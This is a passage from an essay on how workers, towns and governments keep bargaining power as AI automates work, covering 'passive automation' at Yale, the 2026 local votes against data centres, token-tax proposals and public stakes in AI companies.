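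An employer can also reduce its workforce slowly enough to avoid a confrontation. *Yale clerical workers say automation is eroding their jobs* (Deminne, 2026) reports on a complaint by the union that represents nearly 4,000 clerical and technical workers at Yale University. The union says that Yale's adoption of AI is shrinking the workforce without mass layoffs, and calls this "passive automation". A ban on dismissals does not stop an employer from leaving posts empty, and an empty post gives members little to strike over. If 8% of the members left each year and nobody replaced them, a union of 4,000 would have about 2,640 members after five years. Minimum staffing levels would protect the union better than a ban on dismissals.

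### Who still has something to withhold

As AI takes over more work, coalitions will have to rely on whatever else the stronger side needs. The table lists four possibilities and the most obvious way to get around each.

| Group | What it can withhold | How the stronger side could manage without it |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | Support in elections | Move important decisions away from elected officials |
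| Towns and landowners | Sites for data centres | Build elsewhere, or persuade a higher level of government to overrule the town |
| Electricity suppliers | Power and grid connections | Build private power plants |
| Specialist workers | Skills that AI lacks | Automate the skill or train more people |

Even a small group of specialists can have leverage. MarineLink's *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations* (2026) describes contract talks for about 250 watchmen, who inspect the trucks and employees entering the terminals. They make up roughly 2% of the workers at the busiest container port complex in the United States. The employers' association said that a strike by the watchmen would disrupt terminals handling more than half of the ports' cargo. The Maritime Executive's *LA/Long Beach Terminals Reach Deal With Union Watchmen to Avoid Strike* reports that the two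 sides later made a deal that averted a strike. The watchmen's leverage comes from a positive connection, because dockers and truck drivers cannot move the cargo if the gates are closed. This leverage also gives the terminals a reason to automate the gates.

Workers at technology companies may have the most direct influence over AI. Mitbestimmungsportal's *US tech workers push back against AI and Big Tech* describes such workers speaking out and joining unions. As long as AI companies need people to direct research, these workers could delay a project by refusing to work on it. If AI takes over that research too, they will have no more leverage than the workers they wanted to protect.

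### The data-centre ballots

Towns control land that AI companies need, and in November 2026 many voted to limit its use for data centres. *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters approved five complete bans on data centres and twelve partial ones, and rejected proposals to rezone land for data centres. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a review requirement for certain developments. The count of 40 somewhat overstates the practical effect, since nine of these measures were non-binding and three others imposed pauses of only six months.

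Journalists reported mostly local concerns. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, mentions electricity costs, land use and local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, adds anger over pollution and connects the results to a years-long fight by Black environmental organizers. The bans will probably do little for wages, because an employer in Ohio can use AI that runs in a data centre almost anywhere.

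The votes matter more for the balance of power between towns and developers. Suppose a developer would gain $100 million by building in one town and $90 million by building at the next-best site. The first town can demand up to $10 million. If nearby towns ban data centres and the best remaining site is worth only $40 million, the first town can demand up to $60 million. Each ban raises the amount that a town still willing to host a data centre can demand, much as a union's demands raise the pay of workers who stay outside it. To stop construction, a coalition of towns would need to control most of the good sites.

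A right of approval lets residents reject one offer and accept a better one, whereas a complete ban gives up the chance to bargain. In Grove City, Ohio, a development now needs voters' approval if it would cover more than 50 acres, draw more than 20 megawatts of power or use more than half a million gallons of water a day. In Perry, Ohio, developers of very large data centres who want certain tax incentives will have to give the community financial guarantees.

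### Giving the powerful a stake in people

Emerson's third operation makes the stronger party value the relation more. A worker who understands where an AI system fails may become more valuable to an employer that adopts it. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente's AI labor deal* describes how Kaiser Permanente, an American health-care organization, agreed with an alliance of unions to bring workers' views into decisions about AI. This could make their work more valuable while the employer needs their advice. But if developers use the workers' corrections to train a better system, the employer may need fewer people to correct it.

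Taxes already give governments a stake in people's work. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, and warns that the economy could grow while this tax base shrinks. Its proposals affect dependence in different ways. For example, a tax on layoffs would worsen an employer's outside option by making workers more expensive to replace, but it would not stop passive automation.

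A token tax is a charge on the use of AI. Tokens are the small units of data that a language model processes, and AI companies often charge by the token. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose a surcharge at the point of sale, so a 10% tax would add 10 cents to each dollar spent on tokens. They prefer it to other taxes on automation for two main reasons. Cloud companies already record how customers use their machines, which would help tax authorities check what AI companies report. Governments would also collect the tax where people use AI, so countries without AI companies of their own would benefit too. They also argue that a tax on computing operations would raise less money as models became more efficient, even if AI kept replacing the same amount of work.

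A version of the idea reached the US House of Representatives in 2026. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes the bill, which would take 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of revenue from AI services, whichever raised more. These rates would apply when unemployment was 5% or less and would rise with unemployment. The money would create jobs in areas such as construction, child care and elder care.

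The jobs would probably help workers more than the higher price of AI would. If AI costs the employer in the opening example 12 points and suppliers pass on the whole 2% tax, the employer's outside option falls only from 12 to 11.76, and the worker's balanced share rises from 6 to 6.12. Raising her share to 10 through the price alone would take a tax of about 67%. The design that Irwin and colleagues prefer would not directly affect this employer, because it exempts AI services that businesses buy to produce something else.

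They hope that token taxes will help prevent governments from neglecting their citizens, as some oil-rich governments do. But a government funded by token taxes needs its workers less, just as one funded by oil does. It would still need people who can afford AI services, because the tax falls on final consumers. The tax can pay for public services, but it gives the government little financial reason to support people who live on public money. If the government pays someone $1,000 a month and she spends $100 of it on AI services taxed at 10%, it gets back $10, so it would still save $990 by stopping the payment.

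### Whether such rules would last

Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass token taxes before they lose the incentive to. This advice assumes that a rule can outlast the dependence that helped create it. The right to vote outlasted conscription in Britain and the United States, but both countries still needed the same people as workers and taxpayers.

A tax on AI may face more opposition as it becomes more important. A 2% tax on $100 billion of annual sales takes $2 billion from the industry. On $5 trillion, it takes $100 billion, so the companies would gain 50 times as much from its repeal. Workers would also have less to threaten the companies with. But people whose wages the tax paid, such as builders and carers, would defend it, and they would still have votes.

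The tax could also fail without being repealed. Irwin and colleagues note that AI companies could report too few tokens, and that other firms could avoid buying tokens by running open models on their own machines. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to check token counts from outside a model, so for now auditors would need access to its internal workings. They suggest research into registers of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware to address firms that run their own models. Such monitoring would close a loophole, but it would also give governments more control over the computers people might use to avoid depending on a large provider.

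The United States could also threaten smaller countries with tariffs over token taxes, as it did when European governments taxed digital services. Irwin and colleagues recommend that countries act together, as the European Union did with its data protection law. This is again a coalition against a stronger party, but any country that stays out could offer AI companies a tax-free market.

Public ownership could give people more lasting influence if it came with control. Sanders's bill would give a public fund voting shares in AI companies, which he said would let the public refuse harmful developments. Roll Call reports that President Trump and OpenAI have also supported some form of public stake in AI, but OpenAI's proposal does not include voting shares. Without votes, people who received dividends would still have nothing to withhold and would be as easy to ignore as before. However, under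 Sanders's bill the president would appoint the fund's seven board members, subject to Senate confirmation, so citizens could influence the companies only through elections. The government would also profit from its shares when the companies sold systems that replaced workers.

Rules are more likely to last if they require the powerful to keep seeking people's approval. Grove City's voters can defend their interests each time a developer applies, without having to win a new law. People protected only by a payment have no such opportunity. But a right of approval depends on courts and officials to enforce it, and a state legislature might take it away.

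### Doing without

The complete bans on data centres are an example of withdrawal if the residents have decided they can do without the investment. Promises of jobs or tax revenue then give a developer no power over them. The town gives up whatever the data centre would have brought, which is easier for a prosperous town than a poor one. A developer could undo the withdrawal by waiting until the town's finances worsen and then repeating the offer.

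Workers have less room to withdraw. If a worker spends $2,000 of a $3,000 monthly wage on rent, food and medicine, cutting everything else would reduce her need for the wage by at most a third. Cheap AI services would do little to reduce the $2,000.

AI users can withdraw more easily at first than later. Dorri and Zwick expect people who repeatedly ask a system what they decided or promised to lose confidence in their own memory. They think this effect will be weaker if designers present the system as an aid to memory instead of a replacement for it. A user who keeps her own notes has less to lose by leaving. But if her employer expects the output of someone who uses AI, or a public office accepts applications only through an AI system, she cannot stop using AI without risking her job or her benefits.
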